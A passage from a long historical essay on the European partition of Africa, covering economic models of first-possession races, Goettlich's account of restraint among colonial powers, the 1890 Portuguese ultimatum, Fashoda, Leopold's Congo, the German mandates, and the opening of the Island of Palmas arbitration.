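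Old political frontiers directly affected 66 of the 107 borders, or 62 per cent. The researchers counted a border only if they had evidence that Europeans had deliberately put it where they knew such a frontier lay. They describe this as a subjective assessment and have published over a hundred pages of notes so that others can check it. The 62 per cent also includes the frontiers of white settlements in southern Africa, Ottoman lands in the north, Liberia and the grazing grounds of some nomadic peoples. Precolonial African states influenced 47 borders, or 44 per cent.

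A statistical test supports the same conclusion. The researchers divided the continent into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across at the equator, and mapped the precolonial territory of 46 African states. Allowing for geography and other differences, a square on the edge of one of these states had a 24 per cent chance of containing a colonial border, against 14 per cent otherwise. A square wholly inside a state had a 7 per cent chance, against 16 per cent otherwise. Water mattered even more, with a border running through half of the squares that contained one of Africa's ten largest lakes.

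Straight borders are less common in Africa than people suppose. Paine and colleagues find that lines of latitude and longitude are the main feature of 18 per cent of the continent's borders, and that straight lines of any kind are the main feature of 37 per cent, mostly in deserts. In 2011 the economists Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski wrote that 80 per cent of African borders follow lines of latitude and longitude.

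The findings show that governments did not draw the borders at random, but governments could follow a pattern and still disregard the people they divided. The Ewe, who lived on both sides of the line between British and German territory, had no single state. When Britain and France took over Germany's colonies after the First World War, they discussed reuniting the Ewe but decided against it because there was no clear political frontier to follow. Neighbouring Dagomba did have a state, and a petition from its ruler helped persuade Britain to bring Dagomba's lands together. Africans could influence a border, but mainly when their claims were useful to one of the European powers negotiating it.

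### Why a prize for the first arrival speeds up a race

Under the suzerainty principle, one treaty with the right ruler could secure a kingdom, and a rival who arrived a month later might get nothing. Economists have studied this kind of contest in work on first possession, which is any rule that gives an unowned thing to whoever takes it first.

Yoram Barzel showed in 1968 that inventors who fear being second will start work too early, and Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, applied the argument to land. In his example, a group of farmers in the eastern United States could move to an empty plot in the West. The tools and labour needed to work it earn 200 a year in the East. They would earn less in the West at first, but the amount rises by 10 each year. It makes sense to move when western earnings reach 200. But a farmer who waits until then will find the plot taken, so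 each is willing to move a little earlier than the others. If they discount future income at 10 per cent a year, one of them will move ten years too soon, when the plot yields only 100. At that rate, the losses from those ten years cancel everything the plot later earns above 200.

In *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, Lueck (1995) distinguishes claiming a whole stock from claiming only what is taken from it. A hunter who owns only the animals he kills has a reason to kill too many. If the first claimant instead gets the whole herd and its future young, the waste comes from rushing to be first. Colonial claims were mostly claims to a whole stock, since a government that secured a territory expected to keep it indefinitely.

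### Year 54 or year 23

A numerical example, based on the version of the model in *Property Rights and Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli 2004), shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that occupying a territory has a one-time cost of 100. The territory yields 1 a year at the start, growing by 3 per cent a year, and future money is discounted at 5 per cent.

A claimant with no rivals can wait. Each year of delay saves 5 in interest on the cost of 100 but gives up that year's yield, so delay is worthwhile until the yield reaches 5, in about year 54. The yields from then on, growing at 3 per cent and discounted at 5 per cent, are worth 5 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = 250, which leaves a gain of 150 after subtracting the cost. Discounted to year 0, that gain is worth about 10.

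Suppose there are several claimants with the same costs, and the first to occupy keeps everything. None can wait until year 54, because another would go in year 53 for nearly the same gain, and another in year 52. The date gets earlier until going first brings no net gain. This happens in about year 23, when the current yield reaches 2 and the future yields are worth exactly the 100 they cost to obtain (2 ÷ 0.02 = 100).

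In general, if *C* is the cost, *R* the starting yield, *g* its growth rate and *r* the discount rate, the best date is ln(*rC*/*R*)/*g* and the racing date is ln((*r* − *g*)*C*/*R*)/*g*. The formulas hold only when *g* is less than *r*, because otherwise the land would be infinitely valuable.

The winner of this race keeps the land, but occupying it about thirty years early uses up the whole gain of 10. In year 23 the winner receives 2 from an investment that costs it 5 a year in interest. It keeps losing money until year 54, and its later profits only make up for those losses.

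A claimant with lower costs does better, because it only has to move just before its rivals would. Suppose the rivals' costs remain at 100 and one claimant can occupy the territory for less:

| Its cost | Best date for it | Date it moves | Gain if it could wait | Gain it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | year 54 | year 23 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 90 | year 50 | just before year 23 | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| 50 | year 31 | just before year 23 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
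| 40 | year 23 | year 23 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

It keeps its cost advantage, discounted back from year 23. With a cost of 50, it saves 50 compared with its rivals, and 50 in year 23 is worth about 16 in year 0. If its cost is 40 or less, it loses nothing from the race, because its own best date is no later than when its rivals would move. Lueck and Miceli note that there may be no race if all the claimants know each other's costs, because the weaker ones can see that they would lose. They also warn that such advantages tend to fade as rivals learn to copy them.

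In Africa, the claimants that could claim territory easily were probably those with old trading posts, because they already had ships and agents nearby. Paine and colleagues find that these posts influenced where borders began on the coast.

Economists disagree about how much real races waste. Lueck and Miceli report that Anderson and Hill, in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), criticised American homesteading, which gave settlers free public land for living on it, for causing a wasteful rush. Douglas Allen, writing a year later, thought the waste was small. A government may also have its own reasons to want people on the land early. *Late Homesteading*, an article on the dispossession of Native Americans, notes that scholars have linked homesteading to securing federal sovereignty over western lands against the Confederacy, foreign powers and Native peoples. A settlement that loses money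 can still keep a rival out, so early occupation is reasonable for each government, though if they all do it they still bear the cost of going too soon.

### Paper claims and real occupation

The example assumes that a claimant must pay the full 100 to win the territory, but under the Berlin rule it often did not have to. Suppose that a treaty and a notice to the other powers cost 2 and that everyone then respects the claim. A government would file the notice at once, wait until year 54 to spend the 100, and keep a gain of about 8. Territory would be claimed sooner, but officials would arrive later. Governments would probably spend some of the 8 on faster expeditions and larger gifts to rulers, as each tried to get its treaty first.

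The rule affected the pace of claims and the pace of government differently. A strict rule of effective occupation that also covered protectorates and the interior would have pushed powers to set up administrations before these could pay for themselves. The lenient rule they adopted favoured signing treaties quickly and setting up administrations slowly. France's victory in Futa Jalon came fifteen years after its treaty there, which fits this pattern.

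Leniency also had a drawback. *Right on Time* (Oliar and Stern 2019) explains that, in property law generally, an early award may go to someone who cannot make good use of the thing, while a late one prolongs the contest. Leopold received an early award. He had treaties and recognition before he had the means to run a state, and he then looked for the money in ivory, rubber and forced labour.

Haddock preferred a different remedy, in which a government claims all the unowned land and auctions it when the land is ready for use. Bidders then have no reason to arrive early. But he saw that governments would race one another for the right to hold the auction. In Africa no higher authority could have stopped the governments from racing, but they could divide the land by agreement, as Britain did with France in 1889, Germany in 1890 and Portugal in 1891. Once a rival had promised to stay on its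 side of a line, a government could go back to waiting, at least as far as that rival was concerned.

### The claims of 1884 and 1885

If the rule set off the race, governments should have started to hurry once they knew about it. Germany declared protectorates over Togoland on 5 July 1884 and Cameroon on 14 July, and established its authority at Angra Pequeña on the south-western coast. Britain belatedly sent Hewett to the Niger delta. Craven writes that Peters and Thomson collected their treaties during the conference, but Paine and colleagues give only the year 1885 for the Sokoto treaty, so Thomson may have obtained it after the conference ended.

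Craven argues that the decision to hold a conference encouraged governments to enlarge their claims beforehand to strengthen their bargaining position. This is plausible for Germany, because Bismarck was already discussing the agenda with Ferry in July. It is less plausible for Craven's leading example, France's ratification of the Brazza treaty in November 1882, well over a year before those discussions began. Peters and Thomson worked for private bodies, and a treaty would help such a body win a charter or government protection whatever the delegates decided about notification.

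The dates therefore support Pakenham on the order of events. Governments were racing before anyone had drafted Articles 34 and 35, so the articles cannot have started the race. This is a good objection to blaming Berlin, but it does not address the economics. A race requires more than one claimant, and each must expect the others to respect the claim of whoever gets there first. That expectation was older than the conference, since European governments had long accepted that a discoverer could keep rivals out for a reasonable time. The competition was new. For years, according to Paine and colleagues, officials in European capitals had turned down requests from traders and missionaries to expand inland, because they did not want to pay for land of uncertain value. A claimant behaves this way when it has no rival. Around 1880, exaggerated reports of the Congo's riches and the fear of being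 shut out brought in several competitors at once.

The model explains why governments suddenly stopped waiting after so long, but not why they did so in that exact year. Nobody can check whether Togoland was claimed thirty years too early. The model treats governments as investors who know their costs and returns, but they knew very little about the interior and also cared about prestige and one another's alliances.

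The conference's effect after 1885 is harder to measure. British agents signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers from 1808 to 1883, and 59 a year from 1884 to 1893. The French increase seems to have been smaller, from 118 treaties between 1819 and 1880 to at least 126 in the years after. *African Borders*, a summary for general readers by Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, attributes the flurry of treaties after the conference partly to the suzerainty principle. But the decade of frequent British treaties begins in 1884, before the delegates met, and there is no way to observe how many treaties would have been signed without the conference.

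Articles 34 and 35 applied only to the coast, but between 1887 and 1902 the share of the interior under European claim rose from 22 to 90 per cent. To claim territory there, diplomats relied on treaties, the suzerainty principle and agreements with each other. The articles probably contributed little directly to the partition of the interior. The conference may have helped indirectly, by showing every government that the others would accept a claim on easy terms.

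These calculations also depend on who counts as a possessor. In the ordinary sense, the first possessors of Sokoto or Futa Jalon were the people who lived there. Haddock makes the same point about the American West, where the land was "unowned" only because the law did not recognise its earlier owners. Being first helps only those who can get somebody to enforce their claim, and he thought "mightiest possession" explained more of history than first possession did. The model also measures waste only for the claimants. The people already living in the territory would lose thirty-one years of self-government if it were occupied in year 23 instead of year 54.

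## How far rival powers accepted each other's claims

A race for territory makes sense only if the losers will respect the winner's claim. In Africa they mostly did, and governments that had raced each other to a river or a kingdom usually kept to the boundary they then agreed on.

Rival powers normally recognized each other's claims by treaty, with each side promising to stop contesting what the other held. Britain and Portugal signed such a treaty on 20 August 1890, though Portugal never ratified it. Its terms, printed in The London Gazette, divided their spheres of influence along the middle of the upper Zambezi and barred Portugal from transferring territory on its side to another power without British consent. The article setting these terms did not affect the existing rights of other states, which remained free to object.

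A government might promise to respect a rival's claim because it was too weak to fight for the land. It might also think the rival had the better legal case, want to uphold a rule that protected its own colonies, or care how the rival governed. These motives were usually mixed, and they are easiest to separate in cases where a government nearly refused to accept a claim or later withdrew its acceptance.

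### A century without conquest between empires

Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that European states never conquered territory from one another's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914. Within Europe, they often fought and moved borders when they won. Goettlich cites political scientist Mark Zacher's list of 25 territorial conflicts between 1815 and 1917, 20 of which ended in a transfer of territory.

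His main comparison uses data from Kalevi Holsti, who classified wars since 1648 by what the states were fighting about. Goettlich keeps only the wars between European states:

| Period | Wars between European states | Wars of colonial competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1648–1713 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 1715–1814 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| 1815–1914 | 18 | 0 |

With so few wars, the fall could be due to chance. If each of the 18 later wars had had the same 14 per cent chance as the earlier ones of being about colonies, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that none of them was. But Holsti left out some eighteenth-century colonial fighting that he did not consider fully part of the European system, so the real fall was probably steeper.

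Goettlich also checked a dataset of every territorial change since 1815, in which each transfer of a colony between European states before 1914 is a cession without fighting. In another dataset, he found thirteen transfers of whole colonies, all by sale, exchange or agreement. For example, Denmark sold Britain its posts on the Gold Coast in 1850, and Spain sold Germany the Caroline and Mariana islands in 1899. He then looked at twelve groups of neighbouring colonies whose borders changed between 1886 and 1914, and found no case of a European power seizing land across a boundary it had agreed to.

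The result depends on who counts as European. Goettlich leaves out the Spanish-American War of 1898, in which the United States took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the only colonial war Holsti recorded in the period. He also leaves out Italy's conquest of Tripolitania from the Ottoman Empire in 1911. His count excludes Britain's conquest of the two Boer republics in southern Africa because they were independent states, not European colonies. Goettlich replies that adding the American and Japanese wars would make only two exceptions, against 44 lasting conquests worldwide between 1945 and 2017. That comparison makes the nineteenth century look better than it should, because it compares the colonies of a few European states with the territory of every state in the world.

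The narrower finding that a particular group of powers did not take one another's colonies still holds. Goettlich calls their behaviour an "etiquette of thieves" because they cooperated with each other while imposing their rule on everyone else by force. An African newspaper, the *Lagos Observer*, used similar terms in February 1885, writing that the world had perhaps never witnessed "a robbery on so large a scale" (quoted in African Arguments, 2024).

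### Shared rules or peace in Europe

Goettlich attributes the restraint to rules that European states developed after the Napoleonic Wars. Under the Concert of Europe, the great powers recognised each other as jointly responsible for order and were suspicious of one-sided changes to borders. Lawyers held that a state's territory was inviolable, meaning that no other state could take hostile action inside it. Governments also replaced vague frontiers with exact lines, and a government that crossed a line it had signed was breaking its word. Many jurists accepted a "right of conquest", but they meant that a conqueror gained authority over land it had already taken, lawfully or not, rather than that it had a right to take land.

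The same rules applied inside Europe, where they often failed. Goettlich attributes this mainly to nationalism. A government could justify a war by arguing that a border divided a nation, and Italy held a plebiscite every time it annexed new territory. Europeans did not think of their colonial subjects as nations, so nobody could use that argument to move a colonial border. Europeans also believed they shared a civilising mission, and the small white populations in the colonies feared that a war among Europeans would encourage rebellion.

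A simpler explanation is that no two European states with an active colonial rivalry fought each other between 1815 and 1914, over colonies or anything else. Britain and France had seized each other's colonies during the general wars of the eighteenth century, but they fought no such war in the nineteenth century after 1815, so they had no occasion to do it again.

Goettlich accepts that complete restraint would have been unlikely without this peace, but thinks peace cannot be the whole explanation, because colonial powers still fought one another. France fought Spain in 1822–23 and the Netherlands in 1830–33, and Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War. He also points out that colonial quarrels had helped to cause European wars before 1815, and asks why the quarrels of the 1880s and 1890s did not.

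The three wars give Goettlich's argument little support, because they took place before the countries involved had serious colonial rivalries. He notes that Britain and Russia were at war only before their empires came within reach of each other in Central Asia. The treatment of the Ottoman Empire is better evidence. The great powers had committed themselves to its territorial integrity in 1856, and it took part in the Berlin Conference, yet Europeans repeatedly took its land by force while leaving the colonies of Belgium and Portugal alone. Military weakness cannot explain the difference. Goettlich attributes it to the European belief that a Muslim empire was not fully "civilised".

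Goettlich also examines crises that came close to war. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, in territory that Britain had promised to defend. A commission already working on the Afghan border continued even as the two governments prepared for war. Russia kept Panjdeh but gave up other, undisputed land in exchange. Goettlich takes this as a sign that Russia did not think victory alone entitled it to Panjdeh.

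On the Niger in the late 1890s, British detachments took up positions behind the most advanced French posts, with orders not to start fighting. They raised British flags near French ones. Frederick Lugard, a British commander, told a subordinate not to enter the French posts themselves, because it was "far better to stick to the rules of the game, such as it is". In London the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was deciding which places to concede, and preferred to give up Bona because Britain's title there seemed to him "positively bad". He was trying to limit Britain's losses rather than obey the law, but a bad title made a place easier to concede, so titles had some influence even on private decisions.

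### Portugal's claim and the ultimatum of 1890

In 1886 Portugal made treaties with France and Germany to support its claim to a belt of land across Africa, from Angola on the Atlantic to Mozambique on the Indian Ocean. Pinto Coelho explains in *Lord Salisbury's 1890 Ultimatum to Portugal and Anglo-Portuguese Relations* that the Portuguese foreign minister, Henrique de Barros Gomes, presented maps with the belt coloured pink. The claim became known as the Rose Coloured Map. Portugal argued that its people had discovered and travelled through the region long before anyone else.

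Britain objected in August 1887 that it could not recognise Portuguese sovereignty where Portugal had "not practically taken possession" and had no authority able to govern. Pinto Coelho writes that Article 35 of the Berlin Act had rejected claims based on discovery. But that article applied only to the coasts, and most of the disputed land was far inland. Britain was therefore holding Portugal to a stricter test than the delegates had agreed, and had got its own protectorates exempted from it.

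Portugal tried to meet the standard of effective occupation in November 1889 by decreeing a new district called Zumbo, which covered much of Mashonaland (in modern Zimbabwe) and a large area north of the Zambezi. The decree, translated in The London Gazette's *Correspondence respecting Mashonaland and the Nyassa and Shire districts*, gave the district a staff of 25, including a governor, a doctor, a priest and twelve privates, with as many local troops as they might need. Salisbury answered that Britain recognised Portuguese occupation at Tete and Zumbo and knew of none anywhere else.

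His own case relied on occupation only in places. In the same despatch, published in The London Gazette's *Mashonaland and Makalakaland*, he described Mashonaland as under British "influence" because of an 1888 agreement with Lobengula, the Ndebele king. Further north he cited treaties with peoples along the Loangwa River and British settlements on the Shire River and Lake Nyasa. He admitted that large tracts beyond these were still unoccupied, but argued that the world owed its knowledge of them mainly to British explorers. This was an argument from discovery, which he would not accept from Portugal. The *Fortnightly Review*, a British magazine that took Britain's side, concluded that only Lobengula had effectively occupied the lands claimed by the British South Africa Company, which would give him the best claim under the occupation test.

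The quarrel became dangerous after 8 November 1889, when an expedition under the Portuguese explorer Serpa Pinto fought the Makololo people near the Shire. Portugal said the expedition was scientific and had defended itself. Britain called the fighting an attack on territory under British authority.

Barros Gomes proposed settling the dispute under Article 12 of the Berlin Act, which required mediation, and allowed arbitration, for serious disputes in the Congo free-trade zone. That zone reached the Indian Ocean. In his letter, printed in The London Gazette, he argued that Britain had itself brought the Shire and Nyasa region within the article by denying Portugal's historical right to it and declaring a protectorate there. If Britain had accepted that right, he reasoned, no question would have arisen. The argument was ingenious and fairly strong, at least for that region. A cable of 10 January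 1890, in *England and Portugal* on the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, confirmed that Britain had refused arbitration.

On the same day Salisbury instructed his minister in Lisbon, George Petre, to demand that Portugal immediately telegraph orders for all its troops to leave the Shire, the Makololo country and Mashonaland. If Petre had no satisfactory answer by ten o'clock the next evening, he was to summon HMS *Enchantress* from the Spanish port of Vigo. If there was still no answer when the ship reached Lisbon, he was to close the legation and leave. Portugal's Council of State met that night under the king. On 12 January the government gave way, citing the "imminent rupture of relations". In its note, also printed in The London Gazette, it reserved all its rights and protested that Article 12 entitled it to mediation or arbitration.

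Portugal had little support abroad. The New Zealand Herald's *The Zambesi Dispute* reported that newspapers in Berlin and Vienna backed Salisbury, and that 20,000 people had marched in Lisbon against the surrender. Crowds stoned the British consulate. Portugal's parliament would not ratify the treaty of August 1890, and Cecil Rhodes, who ran the British South Africa Company, also wanted Britain to drop it. He complained to the Foreign Office that the treaty had given away Manica, which his men already occupied and would not leave. A second treaty, of 11 June 1891, fixed borders that still exist.

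Goettlich counts this dispute between Britain and Portugal as one over new and unestablished claims, resolved peacefully by agreement. But Portugal agreed only after an ultimatum. According to a brief cable in the Manawatu Herald's *Condensed Cablegrams*, Salisbury had also arranged to occupy Delagoa Bay, Quelimane and the Cape Verde Islands, all long-established Portuguese possessions, if Portugal held out. If the cable was right, Britain was prepared to break the etiquette of respecting established claims, and refrained only because Portugal gave in.

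Portugal kept Angola and Mozambique although it governed little of their interior. In 1898 Britain and Germany agreed to split the revenues of the Portuguese colonies if Portugal borrowed from them and could not repay. A year later Britain promised to defend those colonies against all enemies. Portugal's control of the territory had not improved, but Britain had just gone to war with the Boers and needed Portugal to stop arms reaching them through the port of Lourenço Marques.

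### Fashoda

In 1890 Britain told Portugal that an old claim was invalid without officials on the ground, but in 1898 it defended a claim of this kind, Egypt's claim to the Sudan. Egypt had governed the Sudan until the Mahdists, followers of a Muslim religious leader, drove it out in the 1880s. Britain, which had occupied Egypt, did not want another European power on the upper Nile. In 1895 Sir Edward Grey, a Foreign Office minister, had warned that a French expedition to the Nile valley would be "an unfriendly act", but refused to define the territory he meant. France said it disputed the British claim.

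Major Jean-Baptiste Marchand set out from Brazzaville, in the French Congo, on 1 May 1897. Infoplease's *Fashoda Incident* recounts that his party crossed more than 2,000 miles to reach Fashoda, a village on the Nile, on 10 July 1898. They beat off a Mahdist attack and waited for a Franco-Ethiopian expedition that was supposed to join them from the east. On 2 September an Anglo-Egyptian army under Sir Herbert Kitchener defeated the Mahdists further north, at Omdurman. Kitchener then took gunboats up the river to find out who the Europeans at Fashoda were.

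On the morning of 19 September a Senegalese sergeant brought Kitchener a letter in which Marchand announced the formal French occupation of the Sudan, congratulated him on his victory and welcomed him to Fashoda in the name of France. Winston Churchill, who took part in the campaign, described the scene in a history that History Moments (2022) reprints, and put Marchand's force at eight French officers and non-commissioned officers and 120 African soldiers.

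Kitchener could easily have overrun Marchand's garrison at Fashoda. Instead he proposed raising the Egyptian flag at the southern end of the village, and Marchand did not object. The two men discussed their positions, and their garrisons then lived side by side for nearly three months. Churchill called this "polite antagonism" in a passage reprinted as *Life at Fashoda* (2022).

The governments, meanwhile, argued about title. Britain's ambassador in Paris told the French that everything the Mahdist ruler had held now belonged to Britain and Egypt by right of conquest, according to a report in Papers Past. Salisbury also insisted that Egypt's rights in the Sudan had never lapsed. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because the Mahdists could have had a title to conquer only if Egypt had lost its own.

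The French case had a similar weakness. France claimed the place by effective occupation, and also maintained that it had long been French. But a state can acquire land by occupation only if the land has no sovereign, and leading French jurists had recently written that Egypt's claims to the Sudan still stood. In October the French ambassador, Baron de Courcel, instead told Salisbury that France accepted Egypt's claims, and that Marchand's presence was as compatible with them as that of the British force. According to a report in Papers Past, he also pointed out that Egypt's overlord was the Ottoman sultan. These points fairly answered Salisbury's argument about Egyptian rights, but they gave France no title of its own.

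Goettlich describes Marchand's occupation as effective in a legal sense but not literally. Marchand had a fort and a flag, but he could not have governed the region or held it against Kitchener. The Evening Post's *The Fate of Fashoda* dismissed "effective occupation" as a favourite French argument and observed that Kitchener was now "very effectively in possession".

On 12 October Courcel seemed to offer Marchand's withdrawal if Britain accepted France's right to the navigable part of the Bahr el-Ghazal, a tributary that would connect the French Congo to the Nile. The *Spectator* objected that this was a far larger claim than Fashoda itself. Salisbury privately sketched a boundary with some concessions to France, but British opinion was fierce, and he refused to negotiate until Marchand had gone. The *Evening News* wrote that a householder who finds a man in his back garden does not go to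 arbitration. On 3 November the French government, fearing war, ordered Marchand to withdraw, and in March 1899 it gave up its claim to the upper Nile.

Goettlich treats Fashoda as evidence that the British and French governments both believed in common rules. He is persuasive about how the confrontation began. France would not have sent so few men across a continent unless it expected a legal presence to count, and Marchand hoped for a European conference that would let France stay. Common rules explain the outcome less well. Goettlich himself says that France gave way because it was not ready to fight, and that the two sides had no agreed boundary to respect.

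The case that power decided these disputes is stronger when the French and Portuguese crises are compared. Britain argued against Portugal that title required occupation. Against France, which at least had men in the disputed territory, it argued from conquest and from an Egyptian title that had gone unexercised for more than a decade. Britain won both times, and the Royal Navy was the constant factor. Law mattered more once France and Portugal had signed agreements. Neither tried to recover the land by force, and Britain stopped at the agreed lines.

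### How Leopold lost the Congo

Leopold had little force of his own compared with the great powers, and his claim to the Congo rested heavily on their recognition. The United States recognised it in April 1884, and the others followed within a year. They did so in the hope that he would keep the region open to all their traders, though Craven notes that the British Foreign Office was deeply sceptical that Leopold's Association could be trusted to do this.

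In 1890 the powers relaxed the ban on import duties and agreed to keep the right to charge them even after the first fifteen years, in a declaration printed in The London Gazette. In 1891 Leopold seized "vacant" land, which put the rubber and ivory into the hands of his state and a few favoured companies.

State officials and company agents set each village a quota of rubber. They held women hostage until the men brought in enough, flogged those who fell short and sent soldiers against villages that resisted. Officers who suspected their men of wasting cartridges on hunting demanded a severed hand as proof of each person killed, and some soldiers cut hands from living people to make up the number.

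African Arguments quotes an estimate that the Congo's population fell from 20 million in 1891 to 8.5 million in 1911. Nobody had counted the Congolese in 1891, so the first figure is largely a guess. Historians agree that the loss was enormous, but they disagree widely about the total and about how many people died of sleeping sickness and other diseases that spread as villagers fled and went hungry.

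Reports of abuse had reached Europe and America by 1890, when the Black American writer George Washington Williams published an open letter to Leopold. Missionaries sent further reports. Around 1900 E. D. Morel, a clerk with a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mainly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the Africans who gathered the rubber. Morel left his job and became the chief organiser of the campaign against Leopold.

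Campaigners had to explain why an independent state should answer to foreigners for how it treated its own subjects. The Berlin Act gave them two grounds, the ban on monopolies and the promise in Article 6 to protect the inhabitants. Morel argued that these were one issue. If Africans owned the produce of their land, they could sell it to any trader who offered a fair price. If the government had taken the produce, it could get it gathered only by force. This argument united humanitarians with Liverpool merchants whom Leopold had shut out of the trade.

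In May 1903 the House of Commons asked the British government to consult the other signatories of the Berlin Act. The Foreign Office sent its consul in the Congo, Roger Casement, upriver to investigate. In August, before he had finished, it sent the signatories a note asking whether Leopold's system was consistent with the Act and suggesting that the question might go to the international court of arbitration at The Hague. The note received almost no support.

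Casement had known the river in the 1880s, and he found that towns he remembered as busy were nearly deserted. He recorded testimony from refugees and from people who had lost hands, as well as what villages had to deliver and how little they received for it. He acknowledged that sleeping sickness had caused some of the depopulation. The government published his report in February 1904 with the names removed. A month later Morel founded the Congo Reform Association.

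Leopold's defenders replied that a state may sell the produce of its own land without creating a monopoly. They also denied that the powers could supervise a sovereign state, as Nys had argued from the chiefs' treaties. The Berlin Act contained no procedure for overruling these objections. Under pressure, Leopold appointed a commission of three judges, from Belgium, Italy and Switzerland, who heard witnesses in the Congo. He probably expected them to clear him, but their report of November 1905 confirmed most of Casement's charges.

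This was harder for Belgians to dismiss as British envy. Parliament in Brussels debated taking over the territory, and Leopold bargained for as long as he could. Parliament voted for annexation in 1908, and Belgium took control on 15 November. Belgium assumed the state's debts, agreed to finish Leopold's building projects and granted him 50 million francs in recognition of his sacrifices for the Congo. Britain withheld recognition until 1913, when it was satisfied that Belgium had opened the territory to trade and ended the worst abuses.

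Leopold's conduct did matter, since he lost a territory that no rival had conquered. But bad conduct alone was not enough to make a power lose its territory. In the neighbouring French Congo, inside the same free-trade zone, France had handed most of the land to about forty concession companies in 1899. Their agents also took hostages and forced people to collect rubber. Brazza led an official inquiry in 1905, and the French government suppressed his report. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France in the Entente of 1904 and did not want to reopen them. Leopold was easier to press because he had no powerful ally and Belgium was a replacement acceptable to all the other powers.

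Governments withdrew their acceptance of Leopold as ruler but left the colonial claim and its borders intact. None proposed returning sovereignty to the Congolese, and nobody asked the Congolese whether they wanted Belgian rule. Belgium's colonial charter of 1908 banned forced labor for private profit, and the rubber terror ended. But the administration introduced a cash tax that drove people into paid work, and from 1917 it made farmers grow cotton and other crops under threat of punishment.

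### Germany's colonies and the mandates

Until August 1914, no war in Europe had tested whether states with neighbouring African colonies would leave each other's territory alone. When war came, they abandoned that restraint almost at once. British and French troops entered German Togoland within days, and the colony surrendered before the end of the month.

Some colonists tried to keep the First World War out of the African colonies. Goettlich reports that German East Africa had left its two main ports without coastal defences, in line with the neutrality provisions of the Berlin Act. While Germany was invading Belgium, the Belgian government ordered its forces in the Congo not to attack the neighbouring German colonies. The *East African Standard*, the only daily newspaper in British Kenya, argued that settlers on both sides should keep carrying "the white man's burden" together. The attempt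 at neutrality failed mainly because the British government opposed it.

Goettlich takes these efforts as proof that the Act had some legal force and that colonial officials felt a racial solidarity. They are good evidence of what officials in the colonies wanted. But the governments in Europe made the decision, and once they were at war, each had more to gain from taking the enemy's colonies than from respecting them. This supports the simpler explanation that shared rules helped to stop colonial disputes from causing wars but could not protect colonies in a war that had started for other reasons.

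By the end of 1916 the Allies had taken Togoland, South West Africa, Cameroon and most of German East Africa. Germany gave up all its overseas possessions to the victors in the Treaty of Versailles of June 1919. President Woodrow Wilson had called for an impartial settlement of colonial claims that gave the interests of the inhabitants equal weight with those of governments. The Allies therefore needed to justify taking the colonies on grounds other than victory, and they argued that Germany had governed too badly to be trusted with Africans again.

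Between 1904 and 1908 German forces in South West Africa killed most of the Herero people and perhaps half of the Nama by shooting them, driving them into the desert and confining them in camps. Historians now generally call this genocide. In East Africa the German army put down the Maji Maji rising of 1905–07 by destroying crops, and the resulting famine killed many tens of thousands. In 1918 South African officials in Windhoek documented the killings in South West Africa in the Blue Book, a published collection of sworn African testimony and German records.

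What the Blue Book reported was true, but it does not explain why Germany lost its colonies. German politicians had debated the killings openly at the time, and no power had withdrawn its recognition of Germany's claims. In 1913 British and German negotiators initialled a revised plan for dividing Portugal's colonies that would have given Germany much of Angola, so Britain did not then object to placing more Africans under German rule. In 1926, when South Africa wanted better relations with the German settlers in South West Africa, the territory's white legislature voted to have copies of the Blue Book destroyed.

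Britain also asked African chiefs in the captured territories who should govern them, and published their answers in 1918. Most favoured Britain, but British officials had asked the questions while British troops occupied the country, so the answers are weak evidence of consent. Still, the government now thought them worth collecting, whereas the delegates at Berlin in 1885 had declined even to discuss African consent.

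South Africa, Australia and New Zealand wanted to annex the land they had taken, but Wilson resisted. The victors settled on mandates, under which a state governed a territory on behalf of the new League of Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant, which African Arguments quotes, describes the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world, and makes their well-being a "sacred trust of civilisation". Britain received most of German East Africa, as Tanganyika, and Belgium received Ruanda-Urundi. Britain and France divided Togoland and Cameroon. In these "B" mandates, the governing power had to give all League members equal terms of trade. It could use forced labour only for essential public works and had to pay the workers. South West Africa became a "C" mandate, which South Africa could run as though it were part of its own territory.

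Each mandatory power had to report every year to a Permanent Mandates Commission in Geneva. This was more supervision than any colonial government had accepted under the Berlin Act, which provided for no regular reports. But the commission could not send inspectors or remove a government, and inhabitants had to submit petitions against the administration through the administration itself.

In 1922 the Bondelswarts, a Nama community in South West Africa, resisted a heavy tax on the dogs they used for hunting. South Africa sent troops and aircraft against them and killed about a hundred people. The League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission criticised the administration in 1923, but South Africa kept the mandate.

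## How later courts judged colonial titles

Governments could accept a rival's claim for reasons unrelated to its merits, as Britain did when it needed Portugal's help against the Boers. Arbitrators and judges had to give legal reasons, often generations later, when the law had changed. *Intertemporal law* is the set of rules on which period's law decides whether an old title is valid. The Swiss jurist Max Huber gave the best-known statement of these rules in 1928, when he settled a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over a small island.

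### The Island of Palmas

Palmas, also called Miangas, lies about halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the Nanusa Islands, then part of the Dutch East Indies. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in December 1898, and Palmas fell inside the treaty's boundary line. In January 1906 General Leonard Wood, an American provincial governor, visited the island and was surprised to see a Dutch flag on the beach. The two governments argued by letter for years before agreeing in 1925 to submit the dispute to a single arbitrator.

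In *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1928), the United States began by claiming whatever rights Spain had gained by discovering the island, which a Spanish expedition had apparently seen in October 1526. In his award, Huber treated the creation of a right and its continued existence as separate questions.

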